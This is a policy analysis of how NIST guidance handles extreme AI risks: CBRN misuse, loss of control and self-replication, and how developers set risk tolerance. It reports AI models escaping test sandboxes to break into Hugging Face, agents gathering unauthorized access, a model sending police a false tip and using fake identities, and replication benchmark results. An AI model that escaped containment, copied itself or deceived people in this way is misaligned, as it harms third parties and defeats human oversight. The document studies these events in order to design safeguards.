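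As far as NIST's publications show, AI 800-1 has never been finalized. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was one of the draft's legal bases. In the March 2026 briefing, NIST listed three later guidelines for evaluating AI, numbered 800-2 to 800-4, and announced forthcoming ones on agent security and on stopping competitors from copying models. It did not list AI 800-1. The most detailed US guidance on CBRN misuse is therefore a January 2025 draft with no announced completion date.

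CAISI has continued the testing. According to the same briefing, it assesses models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and its agreements with frontier developers let it access models before and after release and attack their safeguards.

### What recent assessments found

Two studies from February 2026 are good examples of the evidence a framework could require. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices using large language models with novices using only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three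 of them.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the novices were not getting the models' best work. An uplift study with inexperienced users can therefore understate what a more skilled user would get from the same models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) argued that written tests miss the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands. In a randomized trial, people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five real laboratory tasks with or without an LLM. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group, so they could not choose a favorable analysis afterward. The group with LLMs was not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence.

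The two results are compatible. A model can help a great deal with reading and planning but barely change the chance of overall success, because manual work is the bottleneck. As of December 2026, though, the laboratory result should give developers little comfort. The trial used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved a great deal since. If a framework required only one uplift study and set no date for repeating it, its evidence would soon be about obsolete systems.

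Some developers now also test whether a model could do the scientific work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In one, the model predicted whether experiments would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics that it could not have seen during training. In another, it had to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. In the third, it carried out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. OpenAI calls all three tests exploratory, and 21 results is a small sample. But the tests address a weakness of uplift studies, which measure help given to a person and provide little evidence about a model that needs hardly any human help.

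### How well covered is CBRN misuse?

CBRN misuse is well covered by comparison with other extreme risks, but less so against the five levels.

| Document | Named | Defined | Assessed | Limited | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for chemical and biological misuse | Partly | No |

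The profile defines the risk of CBRN misuse and AI 800-1 describes how to assess it, but neither sets a limit. Both get partial credit for limits because NIST tells developers to decide in advance when they would stop.

NIST advises that uplift studies be large enough to rule out "concerning effect sizes" but does not say what size is concerning, so two companies could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. Suppose one withholds any model that at least doubles novices' accuracy, while the other tolerates any increase smaller than tenfold. If both got the result that Zhang and colleagues did, with a confidence interval entirely between 2 and 10, the first would withhold its model and the second would release its own.

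NIST had reasons not to set a numerical limit on uplift. The same uplift is more dangerous where suppliers of synthetic DNA don't screen their customers, and much of what agencies know about attackers is classified. A single ratio would also ignore how likely an attacker was to succeed without the model, and whether the model helps with the step that is holding the attacker back. But NIST could have used a test result as the limit. It could have said, for example, that a developer whose model lets novices match experts on written tests must complete a laboratory trial before release. Every developer whose model reached that limit would then take the same next step, and the final decision would still be left to judgment.

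Coverage is also uneven across the four CBRN categories. In the profile's CBRN entry, NIST discusses chemical and biological agents but mentions radiological and nuclear weapons only as part of the general category. AI 800-1 has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, but none on radiological or nuclear misuse. NIST's description of CAISI's testing has the same gap, although the Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, belongs to the task force. Agencies may be working on radiological and nuclear misuse in secret, but the public guidance gives developers little help with it.

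Another gap is specialized biological models, which NIST warned about in the profile but later left outside the scope of AI 800-1. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) treats general-purpose models as one of four parts of preventing biological attacks, alongside biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA order screening. A company could meet every objective in AI 800-1 without addressing the other three.

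No US document in the table creates a legal duty, though the legal defense Texas offers gives companies some reason to follow the profile. Gounder pointed out that Anthropic blocked its five cases voluntarily and argued that no legal guardrails protect against such use. Some newer laws on frontier models do include duties concerning these weapons, so the claim is too broad for AI law as a whole, but it is accurate about NIST's guidance. Under that guidance, another company could have reviewed the same five cases, judged them within its risk tolerance, and left the accounts open.

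## Loss of control and autonomous replication

Loss of control, unlike CBRN misuse, can occur without an attacker. An analyst therefore has to start with the system and the people responsible for it, and decide when those people have lost control. Experts disagree about when that is.

### Degrees of loss of control

One of the most detailed attempts to define loss of control comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 of these scenarios described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. The team compared the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

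| Degree | What happens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | A system departs from what people intended, and they can stop it easily and cheaply | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | A system does great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | The harm is permanent and affects all of humanity, as in extinction | Existential catastrophe |

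The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They do not count deviation as loss of control. One of their examples of deviation is a coding system that deleted an entire database despite instructions to change nothing.

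They placed each scenario on two scales from 0 to 100, using the same formula for both:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the cheapest scenario, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Because one cost estimate determines both scores, persistence can never differ from severity. A model that had copied itself to servers nobody can find, but had done no damage yet, would score near zero on persistence, even though its persistence is the problem. The lower boundary is also somewhat arbitrary, since a line at $10 billion would have sorted the 12 scenarios the same way. Stix and colleagues say they intend the boundaries as aids to intuition, not exact limits.

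The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, defines loss of control differently, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." This definition does not depend on cost, so the hidden copy would count as loss of control under it but not under Apollo's. A system that did $3 billion of damage before engineers shut it down by a known procedure would count under Apollo's definition but probably not under the report's. The 2026 edition may be closer to Apollo's definition, because ASIS International, a security industry association, summarizes it as including cases where regaining control is possible but expensive.

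Both definitions are hard to use in a risk framework because someone has to act on the first day of an incident, before anyone knows how much harm it will cause or whether it will prove permanent. A definition based only on whether people can still direct and stop the system is easier to apply in time, although it also covers minor cases. Official texts in the United States, China, California and the European Union each use their own wording.

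### Malfunction, misuse and handover

The law-firm blog Inside Privacy notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* classifies loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside fabricated information and flawed code. Most malfunctions don't cause loss of control, because an operator can still correct the system or take it offline. This grouping could mislead someone writing a framework, because the usual remedy for malfunctions is to make systems more reliable, and a very reliable system that pursues the wrong objective would, if anything, be harder to stop.

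Stix and colleagues separate the cause of a loss of control from the conditions that make that cause dangerous. The conditions are a "state of vulnerability," in which a system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause loss of control. The cause, or catalyst, is either misalignment or some other fault, which they call a pure malfunction. They argue that society will very probably face such a threat eventually, because even perfect alignment would leave pure malfunctions. They give no probability, and the argument depends on people continuing to grant AI systems wider access. Their practical advice does not depend on the forecast, because an organization can restrict what a system is allowed to do without knowing which fault might occur.

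When an AI system is misused, someone still controls it, but misuse can turn into loss of control. For example, a criminal who releases a self-copying AI agent is misusing it, and loses control of it if it later stops responding to anyone's instructions.

Deliberately handing decisions to an AI system is a different case. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operating rooms keeps control as long as staff can overrule the system or return to scheduling by hand. If the hospital later dismisses everyone who can schedule by hand, it may lose control even though the software hasn't changed. Apollo's three degrees of loss of control don't help much here, because Stix and colleagues excluded the gradual disempowerment of people as too uncertain to assess.

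### What tests of replication have found

Autonomous replication can contribute to loss of control because operators must find and disable every copy of a system to stop it.

*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for measuring self-replication, defines it as the creation of a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality on an accessible device. Eight frontier models succeeded in 65 percent of model-task combinations. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because the definition includes making a second copy on the same machine, which an administrator could easily delete. Copying to another machine is more complex and more relevant to the risk of losing control.

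Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the stages of autonomous replication with RepliBench, which covers obtaining a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing the copy, and keeping it running. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

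Like the automated tests for CBRN misuse, RepliBench is better for ruling out danger than for proving it. AISI notes that a model that passed every component task might still fail to replicate itself from start to finish. Higher scores provide less reassurance, and a score of 60 percent provides little.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026). The researchers told each model to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model there. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

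| Model | Released | Refusals | Successes in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

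These six models installed a copy of a different model, Qwen, because they had no access to their own weights. Several Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, did copy themselves. The most successful one succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after one human instruction.

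Each server had one simple weakness and no defenses, so the percentages would be lower on a well-run network. The trend is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic's models went from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and both companies were testing newer models by July 2026.

Palisade's researchers instructed the models to replicate, so they measured capability rather than propensity, which is whether a model would try without being told. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of propensity in which an agent manages a live computing service under heavy load or short of resources, and its instructions don't mention copying itself. Air and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Zhang et al. (unrelated to the biology study), in which more than half of the models tried to replicate. Engineers also normally handle heavy load by adding copies, so the result is weak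 evidence that a model seeks to survive and better evidence that models may copy themselves without first asking permission.

Some developers have given replication less weight in their own safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once included it among the thresholds for stronger safeguards but had removed it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

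### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

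Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data. It quarantined the model's weights, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by reward) was still on hold in late August.

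The timing of this incident matters more than the damage it caused. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a July 5 security incident did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's alarms went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events a day later. OpenAI had monitoring that would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, but did not run it on these tests.

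On Apollo's scale, this was probably a deviation, because no public estimate puts the cost near $1.4 billion and OpenAI began stopping the runs once it noticed. Still, the ability to stop a system is of little use to people who don't know what it is doing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." Most of the agents' activity served their assigned tests, but OpenAI also found that some agents had left their own tasks to collect access useful to the group, while others refused to take part.

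Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained access to outside organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in an incident database, treats the cases as malfunctions caused by this error. Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, and found that one model still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The company also noted that the models never departed from the exercise or hid their actions. A framework that recorded only the configuration error would have missed the models' contribution to the problem.

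Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a second group of cases, in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, and it briefed the White House. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off web access in all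 its internal tests.

Government testers can have the same problem. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code during an AISI test. The person responsible for approving the code rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to SecurityBrief UK.

### Risks that arise before deployment

General frameworks start with what a system is for and where it will be used. Map 1.1 of the AI RMF, for example, has organizations document a system's intended purpose, its users and the "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed." This works well for a hiring tool, which does no harm until an employer uses it. OpenAI's research model had no such prospective setting and did its damage during a test.

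NIST says risk management should be "performed throughout the AI system lifecycle," and both Map 1.1 and the instruction to "cease" extend to development. But many of the specific steps assume that the system will be deployed. For example, Measure 2.6 calls for safety to be demonstrated before deployment, and the monitoring in Measure 2.4 applies to systems in production.

Internal use also changes who bears the risk. Customers who buy a product can complain and have some rights under their contracts. Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor a participant in the test, so a list of OpenAI's intended users would not have included it.

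### A research agent with unapproved network access

Suppose a company builds a research agent that only its own staff will ever use. The agent designs experiments, writes the code and runs it on the company's computers. During an overnight test, the agent gains access to the open internet without anyone's approval and searches another organization's servers for the answers to its test.

Before the test, the team had worked through Map and recorded the agent's purpose, its 40 users and its setting, which was the company's own computers. The team listed wasted computing time and false results as possible impacts, but not harm to outsiders, because the agent was never supposed to reach them. A more careful team could have added unapproved network access as a development risk, but it would have had to think of that unprompted.

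NIST's Measure function makes the risk worse in one respect. It treats testing as a way to discover risks, but testing this agent is also the most dangerous thing the company does with it. Evaluators often remove safeguards to find the limits of what a model can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their cybersecurity tests. The company follows Measure 2.6 and 2.7 by scheduling thorough safety and security tests, but nobody watches the overnight run because Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring only in production.

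In the morning an engineer notices the traffic and decides that the agent's results are inconsistent with its intended use, which is the condition for deactivating it under Manage 2.4. The project leader wants to let the remaining runs finish, because the agent's answers were correct and finding answers was its job. NIST's text supports either position. Under Manage 4.3 the company should tell those affected, including the other organization, but NIST sets no deadline. The company could let the runs finish, write to the other organization three months later, and still describe itself as following the AI RMF.

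### What a framework would need

To catch this case, a framework would need scope over internal use, a trigger, the power to halt and a duty to report.

Scope could depend on what a model can do and what it can access, whatever its purpose. OpenAI now requires that the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. A government could set a similar rule using a public capability test. Stix and colleagues take a compatible approach, listing AI research and development among the high-stakes settings in which developers should restrict a system's permissions.

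The trigger should be an event that an engineer can observe, such as unapproved network access or an unapproved copy of the model, so that nobody has to judge in the moment whether a "catastrophic risk" is present. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A sensitive trigger will produce false alarms. Anthropic's own review found several configuration errors that models had used without compromising anything external. But developers can tolerate more false alarms in testing than in deployment, because interrupting one test usually does less harm than switching off a hospital's scheduling system.

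A power to halt also needs a default for when colleagues disagree. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The project leader in the example would then have to justify continuing. Half an hour may be about right for now. The Qwen model in Palisade's demonstration took an average of 54 minutes to reach each new machine, so if the alarm went off at the start, a halt after 30 minutes could come before the first copy was running. A faster model would require an automatic halt, which OpenAI says it is working toward.

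Reports would have to reach people outside the project, including some outside the company, by a fixed deadline. OpenAI's early observations in May did not reach the people who needed them in July. Anthropic did not find one of its four intrusions, from January 2026, until August, after it had disclosed the other three. A deadline counted from discovery would not have shortened that delay, so the framework would also need to require developers to search their own test records.

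## Frameworks written for organizations and harms that fall on society

Scope rules, triggers and reporting deadlines can help a company notice a dangerous system, but somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The AI RMF leaves that decision to the organization. An argument from economics suggests that this is a mistake when the possible harm is extreme:

1. A risk framework helps an organization manage risk in pursuit of its own objectives.
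2. The organization sets its own risk tolerance.
3. In setting it, the organization counts what it could itself lose, which is at most everything it is worth.
4. A catastrophe would cost far more than that, and other people would bear the rest.
5. An organization can therefore follow the framework faithfully and accept a risk that society would refuse.

The conclusion is only that an organization *can* do this, so a few conscientious companies are not counterexamples. The problem would be smaller, though, if most companies were conscientious.

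The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists costs that fall on people outside a transaction (externalities) among the market failures in AI. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, D the damage it would do, and W what the company is worth. The company can't lose more than W, so it counts the smaller of D and W:

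Company's expected loss = p × min(D, W)

Society's expected loss = p × D

Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $5 billion from a new model. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year.

Company: $5 billion − (0.001 × $50 billion) = a gain of $4.95 billion

Society: $5 billion − (0.001 × $10 trillion) = a loss of $5 billion

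The company would go ahead at any probability below 1 in 10, but society would want it to stop at any probability above 1 in 2,000. Between those two figures, a company that manages its own risk well makes the wrong choice for everyone else.

Once D exceeds W, greater damage also doesn't increase the company's expected loss, which would still be $50 million if the damage were $100 trillion. The same cap reduces what the company would spend on safety. A precaution that halved the probability would be worth $5 billion to society but only $25 million to the company, so the company would reject it if it cost more than $25 million.

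The example treats profit as society's only benefit, which is rarely true. If customers gained another $15 billion from the model, society would gain $10 billion overall, and the company would be right to proceed. But it would have proceeded either way, because it counts neither the customers' extra benefit nor the victims' losses above $50 billion.

### What NIST took from ISO 31000

NIST opens the AI RMF's chapter on risk by defining risk management as activities to "direct and control an organization with regard to risk," a definition from the international standard ISO 31000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and includes opportunities, whereas in Guide 51 it is the probability and severity of harm to people.

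Suppose a developer's model could help start an epidemic in a country where the developer has no customers. The illness and deaths are themselves the risk under Guide 51's definition, but under ISO 31000's they count only if they affect the developer's objectives. A developer could make it an objective to harm nobody, but ISO 31000's definition applies equally to a developer that doesn't.

The AI RMF is better than the first premise suggests, because NIST counts harm to society and the planet as well as harm to the organization. A developer that left the epidemic out of its records would be using the framework badly. But for deciding whether to accept a harm, NIST returns to the organization's point of view. It describes risk tolerance as a "readiness to bear the risk," which makes sense for a bank that might lose its own capital, but the developer would not be the one bearing the harm of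 an epidemic. NIST notes that communities and policy makers can influence risk tolerance, but in that passage it does not tell organizations to consult them.

Ziosi and colleagues draw the content of their review mainly from Guide 51 because their subject is safety. They leave out two common ways of treating a risk that the AI RMF allows, transferring it and accepting it, because neither reduces harm. A company that accepts a risk to its own property bears any loss itself, but accepting a risk to strangers does nothing to protect them.

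### Technology risk in the terms of the enterprise

In October 2026, NIST released a draft revision of SP 800-221, its guide to reporting technology risk to an organization's leaders. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes the aim as managing such risks in the context of an enterprise's "broader mission and business objectives." The draft covers AI (under its new name, "super intelligence") alongside cybersecurity, privacy and other fields. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the approach lets organizations express risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms," so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources among them. Comments are due by December 7.

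NIST already took this approach in the original *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, now under revision. In it, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2023) describe boards weighing each risk by its effect on the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation, with exposure calculated as likelihood times impact. That method suits their sample tolerances, such as a retailer letting regional managers permit website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5 percent of customers. The retailer loses sales during an outage, so it has good reason to set these limits carefully.

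Suppose the $50 billion company in the earlier example puts two risks in the same register. One is a data breach with a 1 in 10 chance of costing it $1 billion, an exposure of $100 million. The other is the $10 trillion catastrophe. The company can enter a financial loss of at most $50 billion for the catastrophe, which makes the exposure $50 million. The breach therefore ranks higher, and the executives fund measures against it first.

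An organization's mission can lead it to count some harms to other people. A public health agency exists to protect people from epidemics, so an epidemic would be a failure of its mission even if the agency itself were otherwise unharmed. A company's mission may be much narrower. NIST SP 800-221 is useful for its intended purpose, which is to help leaders consider technology risks alongside other risks to the enterprise. The danger is that a company will also use its risk register to rank risks to everyone else. SP 800-221 does require risk tolerances to stay within the law, so a legal limit on catastrophic risk would override the company's ranking.

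### Who sets the tolerance now

Frontier developers have made little use of their freedom to state their own risk tolerance. In February 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no developer had explicitly set a level of risk it promised not to exceed. Developers were setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, but most outsiders couldn't tell what it was. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0 percent on how it defined its tolerance. The evaluation found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept, or had compared its approach with the norms of other industries.

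This evidence supports the premise that organizations set their own risk tolerance, but it doesn't show that they count only their own losses when they set it. A company that never states its tolerance may be more cautious than society would demand, and outsiders couldn't tell.

### How much a developer can lose

A company that can't fully compensate its victims is "judgment-proof" and has less reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

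Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but several startups probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to judge, because investors might have either provided the money or pulled out. The figures date from mid-2025 and valuations change fast, so the list of vulnerable companies is probably out of date.

Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem. That is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, because a company worth $300 billion could pay for all the damage and would therefore take the whole loss into account, provided a court would hold it liable. But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover, not as an estimate of how bad a catastrophe could be. At $10 trillion, even the largest companies would be judgment-proof, since Trout put their market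 values in the low trillions.

Trout also guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. A race for market share rewards speed, and rivals can copy much of what a company learns from safety research. Founders may also be overconfident. These factors could lead a company to take more risk than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the company estimates p honestly and gives full weight to its own possible ruin.

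### Reputation, customers and conscience

Barrett and colleagues correctly point out that a large harm to society can also hurt the organization through its reputation, sales and liabilities. A company focused only on this quarter's profits may need that reminder. But a company can lose at most everything it has, so damage to its reputation can bring its loss closer to W but not above it.

Customers can punish failures that hurt them more easily than failures that hurt other people. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Competition generally pushed those firms to spend more on safety than would have maximized the industry's profit. The provider could still spend too little, because it did not collect the full value of safer AI. The model covers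 lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, where the incentives are probably weaker. A travel agency that loses bookings because of a bad chatbot can change suppliers, but most victims of an AI-enabled pandemic would not be the provider's customers.

The history of nuclear power gives the argument from reputation more support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US plant operators realized that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual insurer, which uses the inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But federal regulators could still revoke a license, and the operators organized only after an accident. Concern for reputation also led other plant owners to press for a settlement when the owner of Three Mile Island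 sued the manufacturer, because they wanted to stop the damaging information that had begun to come out.

Staff and directors may also care about other people. Companies have blocked dangerous users and halted training runs when no law required it, and in the worst cases executives and their families would be among the victims. The formula leaves out these motives, but it can be used to estimate how much concern directors would need. In the earlier example, the company would not pay for $9.95 billion of the expected harm. To turn down a gain of $4.95 billion, its directors would have to value preventing each dollar of harm to strangers at about 50 cents of the company's money. Some directors might do so to prevent a mass killing, but their shareholders might replace them.

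Good intentions also work less well as the number of developers grows. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse," in which many well-meaning actors judge the same question separately and the most optimistic one acts. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

There is then a 65 percent chance that at least one of them releases it, even though none is selfish.

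### Making developers pay

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its model caused even if nobody could prove the developer was careless. That would close one gap, because a developer that expects to win in court counts less than W as its loss. The company still couldn't pay more than it is worth, so the expected loss in the example would remain $50 million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability that is strict, exclusive to the developer, and limited in amount, as in the nuclear industry. A limit makes insurance easier to arrange, but a limit below the company's worth would reduce the loss the company counts.

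Another approach is to charge developers for smaller accidents, while they can still pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to add punitive damages for the kinds of accidents associated with uninsurable risks. Courts and juries would estimate how strong the association is. The proposal depends on having enough warning accidents, so it would not cover a danger that gave no warning. A company worth $50 billion can't pay more than that for any one accident, so these accidents would have to be at least 200 times as likely as the catastrophe for the company to face the full $10 billion of expected harm.

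Mandatory insurance would give insurers a reason to check the developer's work. Trout finds that the economy is now largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Requiring insurance would therefore be a major change, though the premium itself might do little to deter developers. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover at a probability of 1 in 1,000 is $20 million, far too small to stop a company that expects to earn $5 billion. All US property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, so no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss.

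The insurer would have to reduce risk mainly through its inspections and its power to refuse cover. Critics of regulation by insurance cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking. In response, Trout proposes a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks that encourages a single specialized insurer, ideally one owned by the developers it covers. The mandate would also bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut. But an insurer owned by developers would need outside supervision, since its owners might all prefer lenient inspections.

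*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that governments act as insurers of last resort for harm that no company or insurer can cover, and charge premiums based on risk. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the premium would act as a tax on risk. In the paper's example, a fee of $9.95 billion would make the company's costs equal to society's.

| Arrangement | Company's expected cost | Does it go ahead? |
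|---|---|---|
| Liability up to its worth | $50 million | Yes |
| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance beyond its own assets | $70 million | Yes |
| Liability up to its worth, plus a fee for the remaining harm | $10 billion | No |
| A legal limit of 1 in 100,000 | The cost of meeting the limit | Only after making the model 100 times safer |

The fee works only if the government knows the probability. If officials believed a developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 when the truth was 1 in 1,000, they would charge about $100 million and the developer would go ahead with the model. The developer knows more about its model than any agency does, and has a reason to give a low estimate.

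### Limits set by government

The last row of the table uses the illustrative threshold that Wasil and colleagues suggested for biological weapons and loss of control. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that regulators should set such limits through democratic processes, as is common in other high-risk industries. It recommends that, until they do, developers state their tolerances and consult the public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that the task "cannot be left to industry actors alone." It cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Nearly 97 percent considered it technically feasible to halt work on a model that crossed one. The feasibility result is more useful, because expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to choose how much risk the public should bear.

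Governments don't need to set every risk tolerance. If a company could pay for all the damage and a court would make it pay, it has roughly the right incentive to limit the risk, and it probably knows its product best. The case for a public limit is strongest where D exceeds W, or where the harm is death, which money can't undo. A framework could tell organizations to apply their own tolerance to the first kind of harm and a public one to the second. NIST has no power to impose the public limit, but it could recommend a default, and any organization that departed from it would have to explain why.

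A public limit, like a private tolerance, can leave out part of D, because a pandemic would cross borders and a national government might count only its own citizens' losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their developers if they think other countries are not doing the same. A government in that position might set its limit above 1 in 2,000 for much the same reason the company would.

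## Measuring risks that have no incident history

A legal limit of 1 in 2,000 is of little use unless someone can determine whether a model exceeds it. An auditor can count a hiring tool's past failures, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. NIST's publications differ somewhat on how to handle risks with no incident history.

### NIST on missing evidence

In the AI RMF, NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that a system poses "either a high or low risk." NIST is right, though some people treat a lack of data as proof of safety and others treat it as proof of danger. But a manager filling in a risk register still has to enter something, because a risk left blank gets no budget and is in practice treated as zero.

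NIST set a firmer rule for the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, limiting it to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written and adding that speculative risks of more advanced future systems "are not considered." Future revisions are to add risks as evidence for them appears. Developers may therefore get no advice from the profile about a danger that has never occurred until after it happens and NIST revises the text. That delay is tolerable for invented court citations, but the first occurrence of an extreme risk may be the disaster that the advice should have prevented.

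The rule requires evidence, but the evidence doesn't have to be an incident. NIST included CBRN misuse among the profile's twelve risks on the basis of studies that found little danger, so a risk can qualify because researchers have studied it. Loss of control and autonomous replication are not on the list. NIST's selection therefore depended partly on what researchers had chosen, and been able, to study by mid-2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this sort of bias is general, and that evidence accumulates fastest for harms that are easy to measure and have happened before.

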